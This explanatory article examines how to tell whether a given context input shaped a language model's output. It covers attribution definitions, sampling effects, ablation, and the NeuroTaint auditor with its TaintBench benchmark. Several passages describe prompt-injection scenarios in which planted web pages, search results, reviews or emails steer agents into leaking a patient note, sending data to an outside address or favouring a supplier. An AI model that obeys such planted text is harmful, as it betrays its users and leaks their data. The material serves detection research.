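# How to tell whether a given input shaped a language model's output

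## What has to be decided, and what would count as an answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes by continuing text. Before it writes, it receives a *context*: the user's question, standing instructions from whoever runs the service, documents, results from web searches and other tools, and the conversation so far. Its answer may depend on one of these items, or it might have given the same answer without that item, because another document made the same point or because the model had learned it in training. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *context attribution* for finding the parts of a context that led to a given statement.

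People have practical reasons to ask whether an input shaped a model's output. Someone who follows a citation in an AI-written summary expects to find the passage the sentence came from. A security team may want to know whether a web page steered an assistant into sending an email, and a company that uses an assistant to compare suppliers may have to explain its choice of supplier. Investigators can compare the wording and meaning of the source and the output, change the source and run the model again, or use a model to judge whether the source shaped the output. Whichever method they choose, they first have to define what it means for a source to shape an output, and researchers have used more than one definition.

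### From context to text

Models work on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step the model uses all the text so far to compute a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example in which a customer-service agent has "refund order please" in its context and can choose from only four next tokens. Looking up the order has a score of 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score, which gives 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, and divides each result by their sum, 19.125. The resulting probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

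The software then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one (greedy decoding), or it can *sample*, drawing at random according to the probabilities, so that the agent looks up the order about 64 times in a hundred and escalates about 20 times. Engineers can sharpen or flatten the probabilities by setting the temperature, a number the software divides the scores by before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the leading option's probability to 0.869, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.453. The software then appends the chosen token to the context and repeats the whole calculation for the next one.

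The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 make a passage with a probability of 0.36. For long passages the product becomes very small (200 tokens at 0.8 each give about 4 in a hundred billion billion), so researchers add up the natural logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The sum is the passage's *log-probability*, and a fall of 0.69 in it means the passage has become half as likely.

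Sampling is the main reason why two runs on one prompt differ. A single different token becomes part of the context for everything after it, so one run of the customer-service agent may look up an order while the next hands the case to a human. Setting the temperature to zero, which in practice means always picking the most likely token (greedy decoding), does not fully remove these differences. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one model gave 80 different answers when it received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd they split, with 992 placing Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The answers differed because of server load. The number of requests a server processes together can alter the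 order in which it adds up numbers, which changes the rounding and can change which of two nearly tied tokens is picked. When the researchers made the arithmetic independent of the load, all 1,000 answers were identical. So if someone removes a document, reruns a model once and sees a different answer, the answer might have changed even with the document still there.

### Four questions about one review

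Suppose a purchasing manager asks an assistant which of three firms should supply the company's packaging, and attaches five customer reviews. The assistant recommends a firm called Northgate and adds that its deliveries are dependable. The manager notices that the author of the third review praised Northgate's punctuality, and wonders whether that review was the reason. (Northgate, its competitors and the reviews are inventions.)

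The manager could be asking any of four questions. Does the review support what the assistant wrote? Did it affect what the assistant wrote? Could the recommendation have come from anywhere else? Should a review like this one affect a recommendation at all?

A source backs up, or *supports*, a statement if the statement follows from it, whether or not the model used the source. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call the search for such sources corroborative attribution. They list three tests for it. The statement may appear word for word in the source, paraphrase something there, or follow logically from it. Support depends only on the two texts, so if the manager had typed the same sentence as the model, the same reviews would support it. The statement also can't be stronger than the source. A source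 whose author claims only that a treatment "may help" does not support a statement that it "will help". *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) treats this mismatch as a failure of citation even when the source is real and on topic.

A source *influences* an output if changing or removing the source would change the output or its probability. Worledge and colleagues call the search for these causes contributive attribution. They defined it for training data, comparing a model with another trained without the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended the term to context, where the comparison takes far less computation because it requires no retraining.

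When a model misreads a document, the document can cause a statement without supporting it, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out. Suppose the third reviewer wrote that Northgate had not been late since it changed hauliers in March, after a bad winter, and the assistant reports that Northgate has never been late. Someone who searches the reviews for support will find nothing, but someone who searches for the cause will find the third review and see the mistake.

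A passage can also support a claim without having influenced it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) call a citation correct if the passage entails the claim, and faithful only if the passage also influenced the claim. A model that answers from *parametric memory* (what it learned in training) and then looks for something to cite will choose a passage that agrees with what it has already written. Researchers call this *post-rationalization*. Checking whether the passage agrees with the claim cannot detect it, because the model chose the passage for that agreement.

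The question about other origins is easy to confuse with the question about influence. Suppose the second reviewer also praised Northgate's punctuality. The third review may then have played a part in the model's computation even if the assistant would still recommend Northgate without it. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) accept this consequence in *Did the Model Use That?*. They define influence as dependence rather than internal reliance, so information that merely reinforces an answer the model would give anyway counts as non-influential. This choice is defensible, because if the assistant would have named Northgate regardless, its agreement with the third reviewer is independent corroboration, which is worth knowing. But a finding of no influence in this sense leaves open whether the model ignored the review. Even if the review did influence the recommendation, it may not have been the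 only possible origin, because the assistant might have named Northgate on some runs without it.

Zhou and colleagues' definition also excludes any source that pushes the answer away from what it recommends. If a review praises a competitor, Harrow, so extravagantly that the assistant distrusts it and chooses Northgate instead, the review has changed the outcome. The definition still counts it as non-influential, because the final answer is not the one the reviewer argued for. This suits their purpose of checking whether models acknowledge the suggestions they adopt, but the manager would also want to know about the extravagant review.

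Whether the review should have affected the output is a separate question from whether it did. Suppose the reviewer slipped in a line telling AI assistants to recommend Northgate. Rerunning the model without the review would show influence, just as it would for honest praise. Measuring probabilities can't settle whether the line had any authority, because that depends on whose instructions the assistant ought to follow.

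### Influence that leaves no words behind

A source can shape an output by supplying content, reworded or not, or only by influencing a decision. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two kinds of influence in agents, which are language models that act through tools, and describes NeuroTaint, an auditing system that looks for both. In one test scenario, an attacker hides a confidential patient note in a web page, with an instruction to work it into a research memo in an analyst's polished language. The memo includes the diagnosis and treatment, but no exact string from the page. In another, an attacker plants a search result stating that all findings must go to an outside address before any local step, and the agent calls a data-sending tool instead of the one that runs code.

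In Cai and colleagues' second scenario, the attacker's address appears in both the search result and the tool call. The action therefore carries some trace of its source, though they present the scenario as influence that leaves none. The matching address doesn't show whether the agent would have called that tool without the planted text.

The Northgate case is a clearer example. If the third reviewer wrote that every order had arrived on the promised day, and the assistant writes of "a spotless delivery record", a careful reader can match the two. Now suppose the fourth review mentioned a fire at Harrow's warehouse, and the assistant, which would otherwise have chosen Harrow, recommends Northgate on price. The reply mentions neither the fire nor Harrow, so the manager would find no link by comparing the texts. The manager could detect the dependence only by running the assistant without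 the fourth review and seeing whether its recommendation changes.

### This answer, or answers like it

Because models sample their outputs, "did the review matter?" can mean whether it affected the reply on the manager's screen or whether it affected how often the assistant replies that way. Suppose the manager runs the assistant many times, and it recommends Northgate in 80% of runs with the third review and 55% without it. The review raises the rate by 25 percentage points, but this particular recommendation may not have depended on it.

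The two rates give only a range for the answer. Out of every 100 runs, 80 name Northgate with the review in place, and at most 55 of those would do so without it, so at least 25 depend on the review. At most 45 do, because only 45 runs in 100 name another firm when the review is absent. The chance that the manager's recommendation depended on the review is therefore between 25/80 and 45/80, or roughly 31% and 56%. More reruns will give more precise estimates of the two rates but will not narrow this range.

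Getting a single figure requires an assumption about what stays the same between the actual run and the imagined one. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) hold the random draws fixed. In their example, a model says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If "blue" is changed to "purple" and the model continues with new random draws, it may thank the user for asking. With the original draws, it says that purple is the colour of lavender. Reusing the random seed is not enough, because the edited text is already part of the input and the draws no longer line up with the same tokens. Their sampler adds a random number to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the largest total. On replay, it regenerates the same random numbers at each position. As a result, if token A was chosen over token B when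 their probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, and the edit changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, A is chosen again.

Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how one models the sampler. Different mechanisms can produce identical probabilities but imply different answers about what would have happened. If the Northgate recommendation depended on a single token with two options, their mechanism would give 31%, the bottom of the range, because stability allows runs to switch only away from the option whose odds have fallen. Another mechanism with the same two rates could give 56%.

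Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that finding out what a model might have written under another prompt doesn't require holding the random draws fixed. An investigator can run the model on that prompt, several times if needed, and the spread of outputs is the answer. The original output adds no information about that spread. Holding the draws fixed also favors outputs close to the original, which is a handicap when looking for a small change of input that produces a very different output. It requires access to the sampler as well, which users of the most popular commercial models do not have, so most investigators can honestly report only the rate at which an output occurs. Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, similarly argue that a single sample is inadequate for understanding causal influence in models that reason in writing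 before they answer. The dispute disappears only under greedy decoding with stable arithmetic, because each context then yields one output.

Zhou and colleagues' test combines the two questions. They take one answer given with the source present and rerun the model four times without the source. If at most one rerun gives the answer the source pointed to, the source counts as influential. If three or four do, it counts as non-influential, and if two do, the case is not scored. Four reruns are few, so if the model would give that answer half the time on its own, chance alone makes the rule return "influential" in 5 cases out of 16 and "non-influential" in another 5. That is acceptable for comparing models over a large set of questions, but it makes the result weak evidence about any one recommendation.

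### What to fix before testing

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies the influence of training examples, but its main point also applies to inputs. Influence is undefined until someone specifies the behaviour to measure, the change to make and the process that leads from the change to a new result. The paper found that, for an image classifier simple enough to calculate influence exactly, altering any of these could change how the examples ranked by influence. Two methods that disagree may therefore both be right, because they may be answering different questions.

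To trace an output to something in the context, the investigator must first choose what counts as a source. It can be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a word. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) also includes the model's own earlier reasoning. The choice can change the answer, because the third review as a whole may matter while its sentence on punctuality does not, if the rest is just as warm.

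The investigator next has to decide which part of the output to test. The review might supply the stated reason without affecting the choice of Northgate, so the name and the sentence about deliveries need separate tests. The investigator also has to decide what counts as a change. Worledge and colleagues give the example of the moon's diameter. If the original answer was 3,475 kilometres, then "at least 3,000 kilometres" is a different answer, while "3,475,000 metres" is the same one in other units. A test based on the probability of the exact wording would count both as changes.

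The alternative input is the choice people most often leave unstated. The manager can delete the third review, replace it with a bland review of Northgate, or edit it to report late deliveries. If the assistant tends to favour whichever firm has the most reviews, deleting the review may stop it from recommending Northgate, while the bland replacement may not. Cai and colleagues suggest the placeholder "No relevant information found", but a model could take even that as a fact about the supplier. One question specific enough to test is how much less often the assistant names Northgate when a bland review of the same length replaces the third one.

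## Comparing the texts first, and testing for causes where they do not match

Often the only evidence is the record of a finished run: what the model read, what it wrote and which tools it used. Comparing these texts takes little computation and no access to the model, so it makes sense to start there. NeuroTaint, the auditor that Cai and colleagues built for agents, makes four comparisons, starting with the one that needs the least computation. If none of them finds a match, it assesses whether the agent would have acted the same way without the source.

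NeuroTaint adapts *taint tracking*, a software security technique in which a program marks data from untrusted sources and follows the mark through every later operation. In ordinary software, the data moves between memory addresses, and a tracker can follow it exactly. A language model rewrites what it reads, so NeuroTaint has to infer the connection from the texts. The user lists the tools that bring in outside material, such as web search, and the tools that can do damage, such as those that send email or run code. Cai and colleagues call the second group *sinks*. Whenever the agent uses a sink, NeuroTaint compares the outside material with the call's *arguments*, the details the agent fills in, such as an email's recipient and body.

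Some of that material may have arrived days earlier. In one test scenario, an agent stores a confidential forecast that puts the revenue of "Project Atlas" at $84.6 million. Three days later, in a new session, it retrieves the note and writes the figure into a report. In the second session's log alone, this looks like an ordinary memory retrieval followed by an ordinary report. To connect the two sessions, NeuroTaint keeps a graph in which each tool call is a node, with labels for the outside material that has reached it. When the agent writes to memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels with the stored text, and when a later session retrieves the text, it restores them. NeuroTaint then includes the original document among the texts it compares with the next sink call, because the agent could have used it. A restored label does not raise an alert by itself.

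### Planted markers and matching strings

For the first comparison, NeuroTaint adds a random code to the text that a source tool returns and looks for it in the sink's arguments, scoring 1 if the code is there and 0 if it is not. In an example from Cai and colleagues, the agent's email draft ends with the code "NT-7f3a-9c2e", which nobody would write by chance. Finding the code shows that the model copied from that text, but a missing code shows little about whether the text shaped the output, because a model that summarises a page is likely to drop a meaningless string. Cutting off the end of a document would also remove a code placed there, although Cai and colleagues argue that such a code survives most summaries that cut off the end. Someone must add the code before the model reads the text, so this check can't help an investigator who has only an old log.

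The second comparison looks for shared strings. A *subsequence* of a text is whatever remains after deleting some of its characters and keeping the rest in order. NeuroTaint finds the longest subsequence that the source and the argument have in common and divides its length by the length of the shorter text:

string score = length of longest common subsequence ÷ length of shorter text

A score of 0.15 or more raises an alert. Cai and colleagues set the threshold low because they reasoned that sink arguments are short and even a small overlap is informative.

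Read literally, the formula does not work, because it does not penalize gaps. Deleting some letters and spaces from "No reply to the gas letter" and ignoring capitals leaves "northgate". The score is 9/9, or 1.0, for a sentence that has nothing to do with the firm. Longer pages make such matches easier, and almost any subject line will score close to 1 against several thousand characters of web text. Counting words instead of characters doesn't help much. A twelve-word sentence that contains "the" and "to" in the same order as the page scores 2/12, or 0.17, which is already enough to trigger an alert.

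The formula may be meant to measure an unbroken run of text. The paper describes a rewritten instruction that escapes the string check and says it lacks enough "contiguous lexical overlap", but the original and the rewrite both contain the address archive@attacker.io. Counted in characters, the address and the space before it form an unbroken run of 20, and the shorter text has 57, so the score is 0.35 and the check should have fired. Counted in words, one shared word out of seven gives 0.14, just under the threshold. A run of consecutive words therefore fits the example best. It also fits the test results better, since NeuroTaint raised only one false alarm in 180 ordinary control scenarios, and the formula as printed would have flagged most of them. Even then the threshold is low, because a twenty-word argument reaches it by sharing three consecutive words with the page, such as the stock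 phrase "as soon as".

One way to deal with chance overlap is to measure it. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compares the grammatical constructions in models' replies with those in the preceding human turn and in an unrelated one. All sixteen models shared more constructions with the preceding turn. The overlap with the unrelated turn is the baseline for chance. The purchasing manager could likewise score the assistant's reply against the third review and against several reviews of Northgate that the assistant never received. If the unseen reviews score as high, the overlap reflects how people write about suppliers. Using reviews of the same firm matters because a random text would control for chance but not for a shared subject.

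### Similarity of meaning, whole page or piece by piece

For texts that share few words, NeuroTaint uses an *embedding* model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector. Training places texts with similar meanings in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b* measures how close the directions are:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

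The dot means multiplying the vectors' corresponding numbers and adding the results, and the bars mean length. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. NeuroTaint raises an alert at 0.60, or at 0.85 if the text came from a document store or the agent's memory. The higher threshold makes sense because a retrieval system has already chosen such text for its resemblance to the task.

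Comparing a sentence with a whole page makes a matching sentence harder to detect. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, one for punctuality and one for everything else. The assistant's sentence about deliveries is (1, 0). A supplier's web page has one sentence on punctuality, also (1, 0), and nine on the company's history, each (0, 1). If the page's vector is the average of its sentences, it is (0.1, 0.9), and its cosine with the assistant's sentence is 0.1 ÷ √(0.01 + 0.81), or 0.11. The matching sentence on its own would score 1.

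Real embedding models do more than average sentences, but they show the same effect. Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured it in *LMLineage*, a system that traces each sentence of an agent's output to its inputs. They tested 71 sentences from answers to Chinese questions, all written by a single model from real web pages that included menus and boilerplate. The average cosine was 0.02 between a sentence and the whole page, and 0.21 between a sentence and the best-matching passage. The passage scored higher than the page for 84.5% of sentences.

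NeuroTaint's fourth comparison therefore splits the source into chunks of a few sentences and takes the highest similarity of any chunk. It raises an alert only if that chunk passes the usual similarity threshold and "coverage" is at least 0.10. Cai and colleagues give no formula for coverage. If it means the share of chunks that match, a single planted paragraph in a page of 40 chunks would have a coverage of 0.025, and this comparison would miss the case it is meant to catch.

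Splitting a page also gives it more chances to match by accident. If an unrelated chunk has a 1% chance of passing the threshold, a review of five chunks produces a false match about 5% of the time, and a page of 300 chunks about 95% of the time. Hou and colleagues had this problem when they compared each output sentence with every input sentence. A web page contained between 1,000 and 6,000 candidates and the user's question two or three, so the best match tended to come from the page. The method correctly identified the type of source (question, web or the model's own knowledge) for 50% of sentences. This rose to 73% when they first picked the best passage in each document and compared only those. Long documents still have some advantage, because their best passage is chosen from more candidates.

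A threshold that works with one embedding model may fail with another. The passages in *LMLineage* averaged 0.21, far below NeuroTaint's threshold of 0.60. For a widely used OpenAI embedding model, *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that documents and their AI-written paraphrases averaged above 0.93, while random pairs typically scored below 0.75, so unrelated texts could pass a threshold of 0.60. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), models' answers had a cosine similarity above 99% with reference answers while sharing less than 8% of their wording. The study interprets this as skilful paraphrase, but two models that differed widely on other measures were only 0.31 percentage points apart on cosine similarity, so the measure may give nearly every answer to a question a score close to the maximum.

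Embeddings can also miss changes of meaning. Hou and colleagues replaced 75% of the tokens in a text with random ones and found that its cosine with the original fell only from 1.00 to 0.95, while string measures fell to 0.26. They count this as robustness, but it also means that a high cosine does not prove that the content survived. Shared words can mislead embeddings too. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tests them with a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a third sentence that keeps most of the words but changes the meaning. Further training improved the embeddings but did not remove the effect of shared words. On such a measure, "Northgate is never late" may score as more similar to "Northgate is never on time" than to "its deliveries are dependable".

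These errors do the most harm when the question is whether a source supports a statement. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested embedding methods as detectors of invented facts and found false positive rates of 100%, 88% and 50% on three benchmarks, compared with 7% for GPT-4 acting as a judge. A wrong answer can closely resemble its source in everything but the wrong fact. The same tolerance for factual differences is somewhat useful for tracing where a statement came from, because a model can draw on a source and still misreport it. If the third reviewer mentioned two late deliveries and the assistant reports one, a high similarity score correctly links the sentences even though the review contradicts the reply.

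### When nothing matches

If none of the four comparisons raises an alert, NeuroTaint runs a counterfactual test. It replaces each piece of outside material that could have reached the sink with neutral text in the same format. It then gives a language model the agent's original and altered histories and prompts it to predict whether the agent would still make the same tool call with the altered history. The model returns yes or no, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short explanation. A "no" raises an alert. The confidence is the model's own estimate, and Cai and colleagues warn against reading it as a calibrated probability.

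The NeuroTaint paper describes its causal test inconsistently. The printed prompt asks a judge to predict what the agent would do, but in a worked example NeuroTaint replaces a malicious email and "re-queries the agent", which then does not forward the mail. Only the second procedure tests the agent itself. Most of the details suggest that NeuroTaint uses the judge's prediction, since the confidence score comes from the judge and the queries average 457 tokens, too few to hold two copies of a long history. The judge also sees the planted instruction in the original version and may take its suspicious wording as proof that it worked. If this stage works as the prompt describes, an alert does not show that anyone reran the agent without the source and saw it act differently.

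NeuroTaint neutralises sources one at a time. If two emails each contain enough to trigger the forwarding, a correct judge will answer that it would still happen with either one neutralised, so neither email will raise an alert.

The order of the stages also matters. A text match ends the inquiry, so sources that resemble the output are never tested for whether the output would have been different without them. False matches are most likely among these sources, and only the counterfactual test could rule them out.

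### TaintBench

Cai and colleagues knew of no benchmark that labels whether material from a source reached a sink, so they wrote TaintBench. It has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 open-source agent frameworks. Half are designed so that outside material reaches the sink or changes which sink the agent uses. The other half contain a source and a sink with no intended link between them. The researchers ran the agent on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, five times per scenario, and counted a scenario as flagged if a detector raised an alert in at least three runs.

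NeuroTaint flagged 187 of the 200 linked scenarios and 16 of the 200 unlinked ones. Its *precision*, the share of flagged scenarios that were linked, was 0.921, and its *recall*, the share of linked scenarios that it flagged, was 0.935. The F1 score, which combines the two as twice their product divided by their sum, was 0.928.

The baseline was FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* as a system for enforcing security rules while an agent runs. In its basic form, every message carries a label, and the model's reply inherits the labels of everything in its context. Within one context this rule cannot miss an influence, because it treats every message as a possible influence. But it also labels replies that the labelled text did not affect, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that it may be overly conservative. They mention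 an alternative in which the system works out which messages influenced a reply and regenerates it from those messages alone, so that the new reply can carry fewer labels.

On TaintBench, FIDES scored an F1 of 0.522. It flagged 108 linked scenarios and 106 unlinked ones, which is no better than chance, and a detector that flagged all 400 would have scored 0.667. FIDES raised no alerts on four of the frameworks. It also missed 6 of the 15 scenarios in which an exact marker travels from source to sink, though a rule that labels everything in the context should have caught them. The most likely explanation is how the team connected FIDES to the benchmark. On two older benchmarks, which label unsafe actions, FIDES scored almost the same as NeuroTaint. The two scores were 0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent, and both were 0.760 on part of ToolEmu. The wide gap on TaintBench is therefore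 weak evidence of how good NeuroTaint is, and the breakdown by type of evidence is more informative.

| Evidence the scenario calls for | Scenarios | NeuroTaint recall | FIDES recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact marker | 15 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| Shared string | 45 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 0.882 | 0.471 |
| One or more chunks of a longer text | 15 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| Influence on a decision | 40 | 0.925 | 0.425 |

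The rows group scenarios by what their designers intended and do not show which stage raised the alert. NeuroTaint may have caught some of the decision scenarios because an attacker's address appeared in both texts.

Ten of the 13 misses were scenarios that depend on similar meaning. In seven of these, the agent had paraphrased the material several times. In two, the material had passed through memory or another agent, and one was a deliberate borderline case. Each rewriting lowered the similarity slightly, until it fell below the threshold. The other three misses were decisions that left almost no trace in the text.

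The false alarms are more worrying. Of the 16, 14 came from scenarios in which source and output share a topic but have no link. TaintBench contains only 14 such scenarios, so NeuroTaint got every one wrong. Another false alarm came from the six scenarios in which the model could have written the output from parametric memory. The last came from the remaining 180 unlinked scenarios, which are easier.

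The high precision therefore depends on how many of the unlinked scenarios shared a topic with the output. If 100 of the 200 had done so and NeuroTaint had flagged them all, its precision would have been about 0.65. The Northgate case is difficult in this way because all five reviews discuss packaging suppliers, as does the recommendation. NeuroTaint might well flag all five, and the manager would learn nothing from the result.

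Some settings also depend on the type of case. The string threshold rises from 0.15 to 0.40 for scenarios about influence on decisions, and the similarity threshold rises to 0.95 under what Cai and colleagues call safe-control policies. If those policies apply to the unlinked scenarios, the detector was hardest to trigger in the cases where it should not have triggered. An investigator with a real log would not know the type of case beforehand.

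Cai and colleagues also passed the 203 flagged scenarios to another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to decide whether each action was unsafe. It dismissed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 correct alerts. However, they instructed it to assume that a link existed and to judge only the danger, and their prompt listed topical overlap as a reason why a flagged case might be harmless. The result therefore shows that a strong model can sort these actions by danger when given a hint about the categories, but not that it can identify where the content came from.

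### Labels that record a design

TaintBench counts a scenario as linked if, under its specification, the source should reach or influence the sink. Two authors reviewed all 400 templates and a selection of recorded runs, and settled disagreements by considering whether the source *should* be necessary for the action. The labels do not come from removing the source and rerunning the agent, even though the paper's definition of influence on a decision requires the sink call to disappear or change when neutral text replaces the source. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, take their labels from actual removals.

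The difference matters whenever an agent does not behave as the designers expected. When stronger models ran the agent, NeuroTaint's recall was 0.905 with GPT-4.1, 0.521 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.547 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger models often refused to follow the planted instructions, so the attack never reached the sink. This is plausible because FIDES's recall also fell, from 0.540 to 0.295 with Opus. But if the agent ignored the planted text, there was no influence to detect, and the benchmark counts a correct negative result as a miss.

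The published figures for Opus fit 104 alerts in 190 linked scenarios, which leaves 86 without an alert. NeuroTaint missed nothing if Opus resisted the attack in all 86, but it missed 45% of the linked scenarios if Opus resisted in none of them. The labels are the same in either case, so the recall of 0.547 doesn't establish NeuroTaint's accuracy with a strong agent.

The results for GPT-4.1 mini have the opposite weakness. Some of the 187 alerts counted as correct may come from runs in which the agent would have made the same call without the source. To find out, someone would have to run every scenario several times with the source and several times with a neutral replacement, then label each scenario by the difference between the two sets of runs. That would take thousands of extra runs, which is feasible for a benchmark of this size.

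### How much a likeness proves

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, distinguishes derivation from support and influence. An output *derives* from a source if its content is a transformation of the source's content. Establishing influence, which the survey calls dependence, requires a test such as removing the source and replaying the run, unless the software itself triggers the step. The survey lists NeuroTaint as an example of work on dependence, but by these definitions NeuroTaint's four text comparisons can show at most derivation.

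Similarity between an output and a text often does not show that the output was derived from that text, because the matching sentence may have another origin. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that similarity may be the form of attribution people grasp most easily, but that it does not indicate that the model relied on the text.

In *LMLineage*, Hou and colleagues treat the cosine similarity between a sentence and a source as the share of the sentence that came from that source, and assign the remainder to the model's own knowledge. In one recorded session, they attribute 72% of a sentence to the user's prompt and 28% to the model. But similarity doesn't establish origin, because a cosine of 0.72 could equally belong to a sentence that paraphrases the prompt throughout or to one that the model would have written without it. When the team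 checked these confidence figures against their labels for the type of source, the figures were off by about 45 percentage points on average.

Entailment models estimate whether one text follows from another. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of AI-written summaries of clinical trials, found that their scores correlated only weakly (0.30) with people's ratings of faithfulness across 51 summaries. A sentence about how a drug works could score well even if the trial record never mentioned the mechanism, because nothing in the record contradicted it. Abbas and colleagues tested a separate question, whether a claim came from the passages or from memory, and found entailment scores no better than chance.

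Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether the context sentences most similar to a model's statement were also the ones that most influenced it. They ranked the sentences by cosine similarity to the statement, removed the top-ranked ones and measured how far the statement's log-probability fell. They did the same with the ranking from ContextCite, which estimates each sentence's effect by removing random sets of sentences. Across question answering and news summaries, with two models, removing ContextCite's top-ranked sentences lowered the log-probability at least as much, even when ContextCite used only 32 random removals. Similarity to the question is no more reliable. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) compared how search components rank documents with how much the documents affected the answer when included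 or left out. Models frequently ignored the top-ranked document or relied mainly on a lower-ranked one, and in some set-ups these mismatches affected more than 70% of questions.

A similarity between input and output is strong evidence of copying when it is hard to explain any other way. A random code meets that standard, and so does the figure of $84.6 million if it appears in only one confidential document. An unusual mistake can be even better evidence than a correct fact, since a model is less likely to have learned it elsewhere. If the third reviewer wrote that Northgate changed hauliers on 31 February and the assistant repeats the date, the manager can be nearly certain where it came from, as long as no other review contains the same error. Praise for punctuality is almost no evidence of copying, because any satisfied customer might write it, and so might a model that has read none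 of the reviews.

Even when it is certain that the assistant copied from a review, the copying doesn't explain its recommendation. It may have chosen Northgate on price and then taken a sentence from the third review to fill out its reply. A lack of similarity is even weaker evidence of what shaped the choice. The manager could use similarity to decide which reviews to remove first, but the fourth review would probably come last, even though its news of the fire may have determined the choice without any of its words appearing in the reply.

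## Removing one input and running the model again

To find out whether the fourth review's news of the fire at Harrow's warehouse affected the assistant's output, the manager has to change the review and run the assistant again. Researchers use the term *ablation* for removing a source or replacing it with neutral text. The manager must decide what to change, how to compare the results and how many runs to make, and each decision affects what the result means.

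### Deleting, replacing or altering the source

Deleting the review shows how its presence affected the output. Deletion is the simplest change, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues use it in ContextCite, though they note that they could have used a placeholder instead. But besides removing the news of the fire, deletion shortens the prompt and leaves Harrow with one fewer review. If the manager's question mentions "five reviews", the assistant may remark that one is missing.

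Replacing the review with a neutral one of the same length avoids most of this. For example, the manager could use a customer's description of the colours Harrow's boxes come in. The length, format and number of reviews stay the same, so if the recommendation changes, the review's content is more likely to be the cause. A bland review, like a placeholder, is still not perfectly neutral, because it may work as faint praise.

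Altering a fact is a narrower change. The manager could keep the whole review but move the fire to a neighbouring firm's warehouse. If the assistant then recommends Harrow, the damage to Harrow mattered, and the review's length and gloomy tone can't explain the difference. The altered review may contradict another review or something the model learned in training. Researchers also use such contradictions to test whether a model is answering from memory.

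Even an edit that should not matter can change a long output. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, a small open model, write a story about a treasure hunter named Captain Lyra. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model rewrite the rest with the same random draws. The new story began with the same words but ended with Maeve getting her lost love back, whereas Lyra had lost her crew and family to greed. Renaming the ship, or calling it a "ship" instead of a "trusty ship", also changed the story. The manager therefore needs a control edit, such as changing the fourth reviewer's name. If that changes the recommendation as much as removing the fire does, the manager has no reason to single out the fire.

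### Scoring the old reply or generating a new one

In *teacher-forced scoring*, the model writes nothing new. The investigator gives it the changed context followed by the original reply, and records the probability of each token of that reply given the text before it. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, a set of techniques for making such tests cheaper, give the standard formula, known as the leave-one-out score:

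score = log P(output | all sources) − log P(output | all sources except this one)

The question to the model stays in the prompt in both runs. A positive score means the source made the output more likely, and a negative score means it made the output less likely. If a sentence has a log-probability of −6.0 with the fourth review and −6.7 without it, the score is 0.7, so the review made the sentence about twice as likely. Testing all five reviews takes six passes through the model, one with everything in place and one with each review missing. The method doesn't sample outputs, so the investigator doesn't need dozens of runs to estimate a rate.

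Long replies make the score hard to interpret. Suppose that removing the review lowers the probability of the name "Northgate" from 0.7 to 0.3 and changes nothing else in a 200-token reply. The score is 0.85. If instead the name is unaffected but each of the other tokens becomes half a per cent less likely, the score is 1.0, although the model is just as likely to recommend Northgate as before. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), which applies leave-one-out to the records of agents, divides the score by the number of tokens. This makes long and short outputs comparable, but it also reduces the score in the first example from 0.85 to 0.004.

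Cohen-Wang and colleagues can score a single statement while holding the earlier part of the reply fixed. Scoring only the name this way would show its fall from 0.7 to 0.3, but would miss any influence that came through the earlier text, for example if the assistant had already written that Harrow had supply problems.

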